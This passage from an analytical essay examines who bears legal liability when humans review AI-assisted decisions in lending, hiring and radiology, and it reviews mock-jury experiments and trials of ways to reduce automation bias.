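The nurses and physicians who handled the claims are not named defendants in *Lokken*. The patients sued three companies and up to 50 unknown people, but had not identified or served any of those people by September 2025, according to the two sides' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (Asp and Grant, 2025). Leaving employees out is normal in civil cases, because a company can pay and an employee usually can't. The staff may still have to give evidence, and the patients' lawyers will read the staff's evaluations.

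Criminal law can treat a reviewer more harshly than the firm. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A county prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The company settled privately with Herzberg's relatives within weeks of the crash.

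The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. But it listed Uber's failings as contributing causes: the company had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly, and had no adequate way to deal with the complacency that monitoring an automated car produces. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Managers could check video of the drivers but rarely did.

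Even if Vasquez was more than a moral crumple zone, it is hard to justify the lack of any criminal consequence for Uber, which had decided to leave one person alone in the car. A careless act by the last person involved is easier to prove than poor management. Prosecutors had a video of Vasquez looking down, while the decisions inside Uber involved many people over many months.

A loan reviewer is very unlikely to face a criminal charge for confirming a bad refusal. The realistic risks for reviewers are dismissal and, if they are physicians or other licensed professionals, disciplinary action. English law also allows an employer that has paid for an employee's negligence to recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), in which a lorry driver had run over his father at work. Employers hardly ever use this right, but a reviewer who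 signs a hundred decisions a day might want a contract term in which her employer agrees not to use it.

### The firm

A firm can be liable in two ways for carelessness in a reviewed decision. It is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it can be negligent itself, for example by giving them a task that nobody could do properly. The firm can therefore be liable for its own negligence even when the reviewer did as well as anyone could have expected.

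Suppose a hospital's tool wrongly marks a scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees and misses a tumour. An English court would compare her with other competent radiologists. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists failed to catch more than half of the wrong suggestions. If most competent radiologists would have made the same mistake, she may not have been negligent, and the hospital would then not be liable for her mistake. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was at fault, perhaps because it ignored evidence that its radiologists followed the tool too closely or gave them too little time.

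The radiologist can use research on automation bias to show that her mistake was an ordinary one, and the patient can use the same research against the hospital, because a careful employer should foresee a risk that researchers have described for decades.

The nurse who was refused a loan has a harder case than the patient, because she lost money and wasn't physically injured. English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty of care for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for it. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a man claimed that his company had missed a loan because a credit reference agency still showed a bankruptcy order that a court had cancelled. The Court of Appeal held that the agency owed him no duty of care in negligence. A court might treat the nurse's case differently because a lender deals directly with its applicant, but that is uncertain.

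The nurse can also claim compensation under data-protection law if the lender broke the rules on handling her data, which include a duty to keep it accurate. Equifax won on this point too, because the law at the time required reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and the court found that the agency had taken them. The lender would presumably argue that human review was its reasonable step. The nurse could reply that a review in which nobody opened the payslip did nothing to make the figure accurate.

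The nurse would also have to prove that the failure caused her loss. If the lender would have refused her anyway because of her short employment history, misreading the payslip made no difference. The lender can look for evidence of this by rerunning the software with the correct salary, but the nurse can't, and she may not know that it is possible.

### The supplier

Suppliers usually argue that their customers make the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California rejected that argument at an early stage of the case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

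American employment-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished such software from software that mechanically applies criteria set by the employer. Mobley received one rejection at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which supported his account because a recruiter was unlikely to have read his application by then.

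In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective claim by applicants aged 40 or over. Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

The ruling on agents means that poor review by a customer can increase a supplier's legal risk. Workday looks more like a recruitment department, and less like a company that sells office software, if recruiters confirm whatever its software proposes instead of reading applications and making up their own minds. But the reasoning depends on a statute that mentions agents, so it wouldn't automatically help a borrower, or a job applicant in a country whose law is worded differently.

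Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a claimant must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the supplier was careless or acted on someone else's behalf. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Scan-reading software that misses 2 per cent of tumours isn't automatically defective, since no reader finds them all, but software that fails on every image from a common type of scanner probably is.

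The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

Under one provision, the supplier remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a defective tool wrongly marks a scan as clear and a careless radiologist agrees, the patient can still claim full compensation from the supplier, which can then try to recover part of it from the hospital. Adding a reviewer therefore protects the supplier from the patient's claim only if the reviewer catches the error.

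None of this helps the nurse, whose loss is financial. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might not have helped her either. It would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. But the proposal's preamble excluded damage from a human decision where the system had only provided information or advice, because the Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a person in the ordinary way. The lender could have argued that this exclusion covered its decision to refuse the nurse, so the withdrawal probably hurt people in her position less than people refused by software alone.

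The Commission's reasoning was too optimistic. The employee who confirmed the refusal is easy to identify, but identifying her doesn't establish whether she or anyone else was at fault.

### Fault according to control

Legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta proposes a test for this problem in *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). She compares Spanish and French law and argues that signing a decision isn't enough to make a person liable. She says courts should ask whether the signer had a "material capacity" to control the process and whether the signer used it. She sets four conditions for that capacity, which the table applies to the lender.

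| Condition | The lender's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Access to relevant information | She can open the payslip with one click, but can't see how the software reached its score |
| Functional understanding | She knows what the score is for, but perhaps not that the software misreads some payslips |
| A real possibility of contradiction | She may disagree, but has about four minutes per case |
| Effective power to intervene | She can change "refuse" to "approve" before the letter goes out |

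The reviewer meets the last condition fully and the others in part. Her capacity to catch an error also depends on the kind of error. It would make sense to hold her partly responsible for missing the misread salary, a simple error she could have caught by checking the document, but not for missing a small flaw in how the software weighs employment history. A court would therefore have to apply the four conditions to the particular mistake rather than to her job as a whole.

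The workload makes it harder to blame the reviewer even for the simple error. Checking one figure with a click takes a second or two, but a hundred applications contain several hundred figures that might be wrong, and she didn't know which to check. The manager who set the quota controlled her workload. If she had asked for more time and the manager had refused, the case against the lender would be even stronger.

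Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, as a matter of evidence rather than a fifth condition. That seems right, because a log helps the nurse prove her case but doesn't help the reviewer notice anything during the review.

She adds that poor oversight creates liability only if it caused the harm, and that a reviewer's lack of control doesn't automatically make the firm or the supplier liable. A court has to find out who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions. It may treat a breach of the AI Act's oversight duties as evidence of carelessness, but the breach wouldn't establish liability by itself.

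Causation is hard to prove when even good reviewers miss many errors. Suppose the nurse lost 20,000, and reviewers with enough time catch 40 per cent of misread payslips. If a court asks whether proper review would more likely than not have saved her loan, the answer is no and she gets nothing. Silva Urdaneta mentions the doctrine of loss of chance, which lets a court compensate someone for losing a real opportunity. If the lender gave her application no real review, she lost a 40 per cent chance and could claim 8,000. If a hurried reviewer checked it, and hurried reviewers catch 25 per cent, more time would have added only 15 percentage points to her chance, and she could claim 3,000.

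An objection to this approach is that it could leave victims with no one to hold liable. The reviewer is not liable because she lacked control. The lender shows that it bought a reputable tool, trained its staff and gave them as much time as its competitors do. The supplier shows that its payslip reader was as accurate as promised. Each contributed a little to the refusal, but none fell below a reasonable standard, so the nurse bears the whole loss.

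Silva Urdaneta offers part of an answer, because under her test the court looks to whoever set the conditions. The test works well when one party made an identifiable bad choice, such as setting a quota that left no time to open documents, but less well when the harm comes from several defensible choices. The claimant must then work out how each choice contributed, without having seen any of the records. Her limits are fair to the lender and the supplier, since neither should pay merely because the reviewer isn't to blame, but they can also leave a claimant without compensation.

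Her conditions are more convincing as a test of whether to blame the reviewer than of whether to compensate the nurse. A legislature could use them to decide blame and still ensure compensation by making the firm liable for wrong decisions made in its name, whether or not anyone was careless. The firm chose the tool, gains from its speed and can bargain with the supplier about who bears the cost of errors. The argument against this is that lenders would pay for errors that no reasonable care could have prevented, and might respond by lending less or charging more.

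The patients in *Lokken* avoid much of this difficulty, because a company that breaks a contractual promise is generally liable even if it took care. The nurse can't sue for breach of contract, because the lender refused to make a loan contract with her.

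## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a defendant was careless. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, so researchers have to invent cases to study how jurors react to AI. They recruit adults who could serve on a jury and give each one a short written account of a lawsuit, called a vignette. The patient, the injury and the doctor's mistake stay the same, and only the part about AI varies. Each person gets one version at random and judges whether the doctor took the care the law requires.

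The answers matter even for claims that settle, because both sides bargain partly on their guess about what a jury would do.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

This line of work on AI began with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In its vignette, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the woman in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, so a low rating suggests a greater risk of liability.

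*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Larger dose, AI recommended it | Larger dose, AI recommended the other |
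|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated either dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of the larger one raised the rating by 0.68 points. Participants therefore gave a higher rating to the doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the larger dose (5.09) than to the doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose (4.55). Legal scholars had expected the law's preference for standard care to make it risky to follow unusual advice from a machine.

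The AI's support had a much smaller effect in the repeat, at 0.42 points among Americans. The researchers recruited new participants and worded the question differently, so the drop doesn't prove that attitudes changed. The effect was smaller still among German adults. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor lower for rejecting a standard recommendation.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors who rejected the advice were rejecting correct advice, while those who accepted it had received bad advice. Participants may therefore have objected to the rejection of correct advice rather than to disagreement with a machine. A juror might be equally hard on a doctor who ignored a colleague's correct warning, but neither experiment included a colleague for comparison.

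### Missed abnormalities on a scan

Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 with 1,334 participants in the United States. About half read that a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the rest that a radiologist had missed lung cancer. Participants answered the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*). Bernstein and colleagues counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

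The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
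| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

With about 130 readers per version, differences of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. In both cases, participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when there was no AI. They did not blame the radiologist detectably less when the AI had made the same mistake. Disclosing an error rate greatly reduced blame in the brain-bleed case, but the smaller drops in the lung-cancer case could be due to chance.

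The two error rates are easy to misunderstand. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 brain scans, flags 100 and clears 900. If 50 of the flagged scans show no bleed, its false discovery rate is 50 per cent. If 9 of the cleared scans do show a bleed, its false omission rate is 1 per cent, but it has missed 9 of the 59 bleeds, or about 15 per cent. A juror who hears only the 1 per cent figure could think the tool misses far fewer bleeds than it does.

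In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the effect of error rates by saying that people tend to think AI is "magic" and sympathise more with the doctor once they learn it makes mistakes. This makes sense for a tool whose flags are wrong half the time, but is less convincing for one that is right 99 times out of 100 when it clears a scan, because such a tool still sounds almost infallible. Participants may instead have concluded that a bleed missed by such a good tool must have been hard to see. The researchers could test this by telling another group that 10 per cent of the tool's "clear" results are wrong. That group should be at least as lenient towards the radiologist as the original participants if Bernstein is right, but less lenient if participants were judging how hard the bleed was to see.

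The extra blame after a flag may be reasonable rather than a prejudice in favour of machines. In the example, a flag raises the chance that a scan shows a bleed from about 6 per cent to 50 per cent. Even a tool with many false alarms can give a doctor a strong reason to look again, and a juror can fairly expect more care from a doctor who was warned. The participants who knew that half the flags were wrong may even have been too lenient, since they blamed the radiologist no more than if there had been no flag.

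### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the same research group published a follow-up in *Nature Health*, which used the brain-bleed case with 282 participants. This time the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always dismissed the flag. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other twice, first without the AI and then with it.

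The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the level of blame when the radiologist used no AI. A second reading therefore seems to remove the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, even though the patient's injury was equally severe in both cases.

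AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests one explanation, which is that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine, while two readings look deliberate. But the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the machine, so "deference" is an odd description. Participants may have thought that two readings were more careful than one. They may also have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's flag. Separating them would have required a third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag.

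Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability. Mock jurors' opinions can't show whether it also makes radiologists more accurate. The participants also had to accept as fact that the radiologist had read the scan twice. In a real case, the patient's lawyer could ask for the log, and jurors might be less sympathetic if the first reading had lasted only three seconds.

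### The incentive to defer

If jurors punish doctors for departing from a tool, a cautious doctor has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it. Stremitzer came close to recommending this in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021). He advised doctors to accept a standard recommendation unless they had a strong intuition that it was wrong, and to use their judgement on an unusual one but accept it when in doubt. He added that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still overrule it, because this could prevent harm.

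A less certain doctor might think her own choice of treatment would harm 10 patients in 100 and the tool's choice would harm 13. If every harmed patient sued, and juries found against her in 73 per cent of cases when she overruled the tool and 50 per cent when she followed it, she would lose 7.3 cases per 100 patients by using her own judgement and 6.5 by following the tool. These rates come from the brain-bleed experiment and are only illustrative here. Following the tool would reduce her legal risk but harm three more patients per 100.

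In radiology, the risk of blame pushes doctors towards calling scans abnormal, whether or not the AI tool agrees, rather than towards deferring to the tool in general. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag risks a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false flag usually causes an unnecessary test. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of both scan experiments, says that this leads to anxiety, discomfort and follow-up care for patients. But if the tool clears a scan and the radiologist suspects a bleed, she has no legal reason to keep quiet, since agreeing with a mistaken AI didn't reliably protect radiologists in the experiments.

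Fear of blame would probably make the lender's reviewers favour refusal. If a reviewer overrules a refusal and the customer defaults, her manager can trace the loss to her. But if she wrongly confirms the nurse's refusal, the lender never learns that the nurse would have repaid. A reviewer worried about her job would let the refusal stand, much as the Polish clerks accepted profiles partly because they feared trouble with their supervisors.

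It isn't clear how strongly doctors respond to this incentive. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain bleeds. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two said they did when it conflicted with their first impression. These answers suggest little deference to the tool, although a radiologist can distrust a flag and still order another test to protect herself.

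All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI that explains its advice, were also concerned that doctors might rely on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One worried about how documenting the acceptance or rejection of a recommendation would affect liability. A hospital needs a record of every override to measure catch rates, but a doctor who expects a lawyer to read that record may be reluctant to override the AI.

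### Dividing blame between people and companies

The medical experiments let participants find fault with the doctor or with nobody. They can't show whether jurors would hold the hospital or the supplier responsible instead, so they don't directly test Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to judge two accidents each involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or the loss of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a check on both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

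Three participants began with the same division and ended with different ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all the AI's fault to the company. B kept the company's, victim's and user's shares in the same proportions as before, and C blamed the company less than at the start. The victim or the user took on some extra fault in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, but that figure includes people like B, who hadn't changed their view of how the three compared. In 27 per cent, the victim or user received more than a proportional share.

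The lower figure is better evidence that blame moves from the AI to people rather than to the company behind it. But the experiment had no control group that answered twice without learning that the AI couldn't be at fault, so some of these changes may reflect inconsistent answers. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot is also in a different position from an employee whose firm tells her to check a hundred recommendations a day.

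### From a vignette to a verdict

Participants in all these experiments answered alone, whereas jurors discuss a case before deciding. Suppose each of twelve jurors has a 56 per cent chance of siding with the patient, as in the brain-bleed case without AI. At least seven would side with the patient on a first vote in about 56 per cent of juries. If each has a 73 per cent chance, as when the AI flagged the bleed, this would happen in about 92 per cent of juries. If discussion usually persuades the minority to join the majority, a flag could affect verdicts much more than it affects individual answers. But discussion could also reduce the flag's effect, for example if one juror persuades the rest that software raises many false alarms.

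A real jury would also hear expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues expect one side's expert to favour taking the AI's advice and the other's to oppose it. A single sentence about error rates lowered blame by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed case, so longer testimony about those rates could change the result again. Researchers can simulate a trial more closely than a written vignette does. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) reports an experiment on an older diagnostic aid, in which 1,000 jury-eligible adults were sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial, filmed in eight versions.

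The scan experiments used only American participants and two radiology cases, and the German results come from a single cancer case. None of the experiments tested a loan or job application. English judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury. The double-reading experiment covered only a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag. If the AI had missed the bleed instead, the radiologist might have spotted it on the first reading and then changed her mind after seeing the AI's "clear" result. The record would then show that her first reading was correct, and jurors might blame her more for having read the scan twice.

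## Trials of ways to make review work better

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. A hospital also needs to know whether reading the scan first catches more errors. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. A remedy has to help reviewers correct more of these without leading them to overturn correct recommendations, and they must have time to use it in their daily work.

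### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A loan reviewer who sees the software's recommendation to refuse before she opens the file may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. If she has to record her own decision first, she must at least look at the applicant's payslip, and she can then compare her decision with the software's. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance and makes the person think. In another version, she has to write down why the recommendation might be wrong.

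In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing steps on a task in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it, with help from an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Forcing steps reduced reliance on the wrong answers more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, but they are probably not the reviewers who most need help.

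In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with mock criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt correctly in two cases and wrongly in the third. The wrong rating reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before giving their own judgement. Part of the advantage of judging first is built into the procedure, because people can't be influenced by advice they haven't seen. A firm needs to know whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement once they see a wrong recommendation.

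In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work, and the misleading advice described her silence as a lack of engagement. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for teachers who had judged first as for those who had seen the advice first.

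When the advice was good, the odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times as high for teachers who judged first. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be a real loss. Even a small loss would matter to the lender. Suppose 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and its reviewers have a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent. If judging first changed those odds as it did for the teachers, the catch rate would rise to 56 per cent and the false override rate to about 2.4 per cent. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct about three more errors but spoil about four more right results, whereas the teachers gained because half of their advice was bad.

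Doctors may also do worse if they see a good tool's opinion only after forming their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75 per cent on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it second. The three-point difference between seeing it first and second could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect treatment, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so when clinicians stuck with their own first opinion, it was usually the weaker one.

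### The heart-sounds trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether making a judgement before seeing a tool's recommendation helps when a normally accurate tool malfunctions. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All participants read that the tool had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers made its recommendations worse with each block of ten sounds, so that 90 per cent were right in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the last. Half the participants answered before seeing each recommendation and could then revise their answer. The others saw the recommendation first.

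Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the tool but less accurate than in their unaided first answers, whose accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Judging first therefore gave them sound answers, but they abandoned some of these after seeing the tool's.

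In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the catch rate. It was 65 per cent for physicians who saw the recommendation first and 52 per cent for those who had judged first, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 24 people in each group, that gap alone could be due to chance, although the two groups' results across all four blocks differed more than chance would easily explain. The trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and much stronger evidence that it brought no large benefit here. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so its results may partly reflect confusion about the pictures.

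Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the tool had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed that the tool had become less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the tool. Their confidence in their first answers fell, although those answers were no worse. Given what they had read, doubting themselves was partly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, believes the tool is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that her errors and the tool's are unrelated. When they disagree, she should expect the tool to be right six times out of seven.

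A physician should also expect to disagree with such a tool on only about two sounds in ten, but if the tool is always wrong, she will disagree on eight. The physicians had this evidence of a breakdown, but people concentrating on one sound after another don't keep count. If a hospital stores first answers separately, a computer can count the disagreements and raise an alarm when they jump from two in ten to eight in ten, even if the physicians suspect nothing. That may be a better reason for collecting first answers than any effect on the individual decision.

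Regular unaided judgement may also preserve skill, a benefit that Schlicker and colleagues mention but did not test. But if recording a decision first adds one minute per case, the lender's 500 daily applications would take more than eight extra hours, which is more than one additional reviewer's working day. People may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, notes that in earlier research the most effective forcing steps were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer under time pressure could get around the step by typing "refuse" every time and waiting for the score.

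### Warning lights

A nudge changes how a choice appears but leaves the person free to decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial in Pakistan, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work with or without a nudge. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, it also showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers calculated from ratings by three other language models.

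Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, they would have scored about 15 points higher on those cases.

The physicians received more than a "nudge". A red light meant that other models had rated a recommendation as poor, which gave the physician new information about the case, much like a second opinion. The trial combined the light with the benchmark figure, so it can't show which of them helped. The light seems more likely, because a general accuracy figure doesn't identify which three recommendations are wrong. In the heart-sounds trial, physicians who had read a flattering figure about a tool trusted it even though it was failing.

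The effect may be smaller in a real office. Other models have a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher planted in an otherwise competent answer. They are less likely to spot a mistake they would have made themselves, and models trained on similar text may share many mistakes.

Wrong recommendations were also very common in the trial. Suppose a light turns red for 90 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, about 95 per cent of red lights mark real errors. If 2 per cent are wrong, as at the lender, only about 27 per cent do, and reviewers may start to ignore the lights after seeing nearly three false alarms for every real error. Even so, in 1,000 cases, 67 red lights would point a reviewer to 18 of the 20 errors, and she could spend much more than four minutes on each flagged case.

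The reviewer needs almost no time to read a light, and the expense is in running the other models. To catch misread payslips, the lender could use a simple program instead of a language model. The program would compare the salary on the payslip with the deposits on the bank statement and turn the light red when one is ten times the other.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer check the reasoning and reject a conclusion that doesn't follow, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Jabbour's experiment, biased predictions harmed reviewers' decisions about as much with explanations as without them.

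Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two images. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong.

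| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

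Only the step-by-step argument produced a gain too large to attribute to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that very well, because radiologists who read a step-by-step argument followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got hardly any explanation.

Much of the advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. One analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured that format. But the researchers found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this excludes the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice.

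The list did worst when GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. That would explain why they missed a diagnosis that wasn't listed, but not why they preferred the first item to the second. They may have taken the order as an expert's ranking. The percentages are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, not all from the same cases, so the list's disadvantage could be smaller than it looks.

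The effort of checking may matter more than the format. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in total. In these studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The paper also cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when given a partial explanation than when given none, and less still when shown the complete solution.

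In the nurse's application, a reviewer could check "income 320, from line 7 of the payslip" against an image of line 7 in a few seconds. The explanation "score reduced because income is low relative to commitments" follows correctly from the misread figure, so a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. Verifying a paragraph on how forty variables combine would take the reviewer longer than judging the application.

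The step-by-step arguments also take longer to read. They averaged 189 words, against 63 for the plainest format. At 240 words a minute, the extra text adds about half a minute per case, or more than 50 minutes a day for a reviewer with a hundred cases.

### Answering for accuracy

A reviewer who expects to justify her decision has a reason to consider the case more carefully, but the effect should depend on which decisions she has to justify. Polish clerks feared questions about the profiles they changed, which encouraged them to agree with the software. To encourage accuracy instead, a lender would have to examine confirmed recommendations as closely as overrides.

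Rewards for accuracy don't guarantee this either. The European recruiters and bankers could earn more by picking good applicants, and the discriminatory model still shifted their choices. Since they all had the same incentive, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without the incentive.

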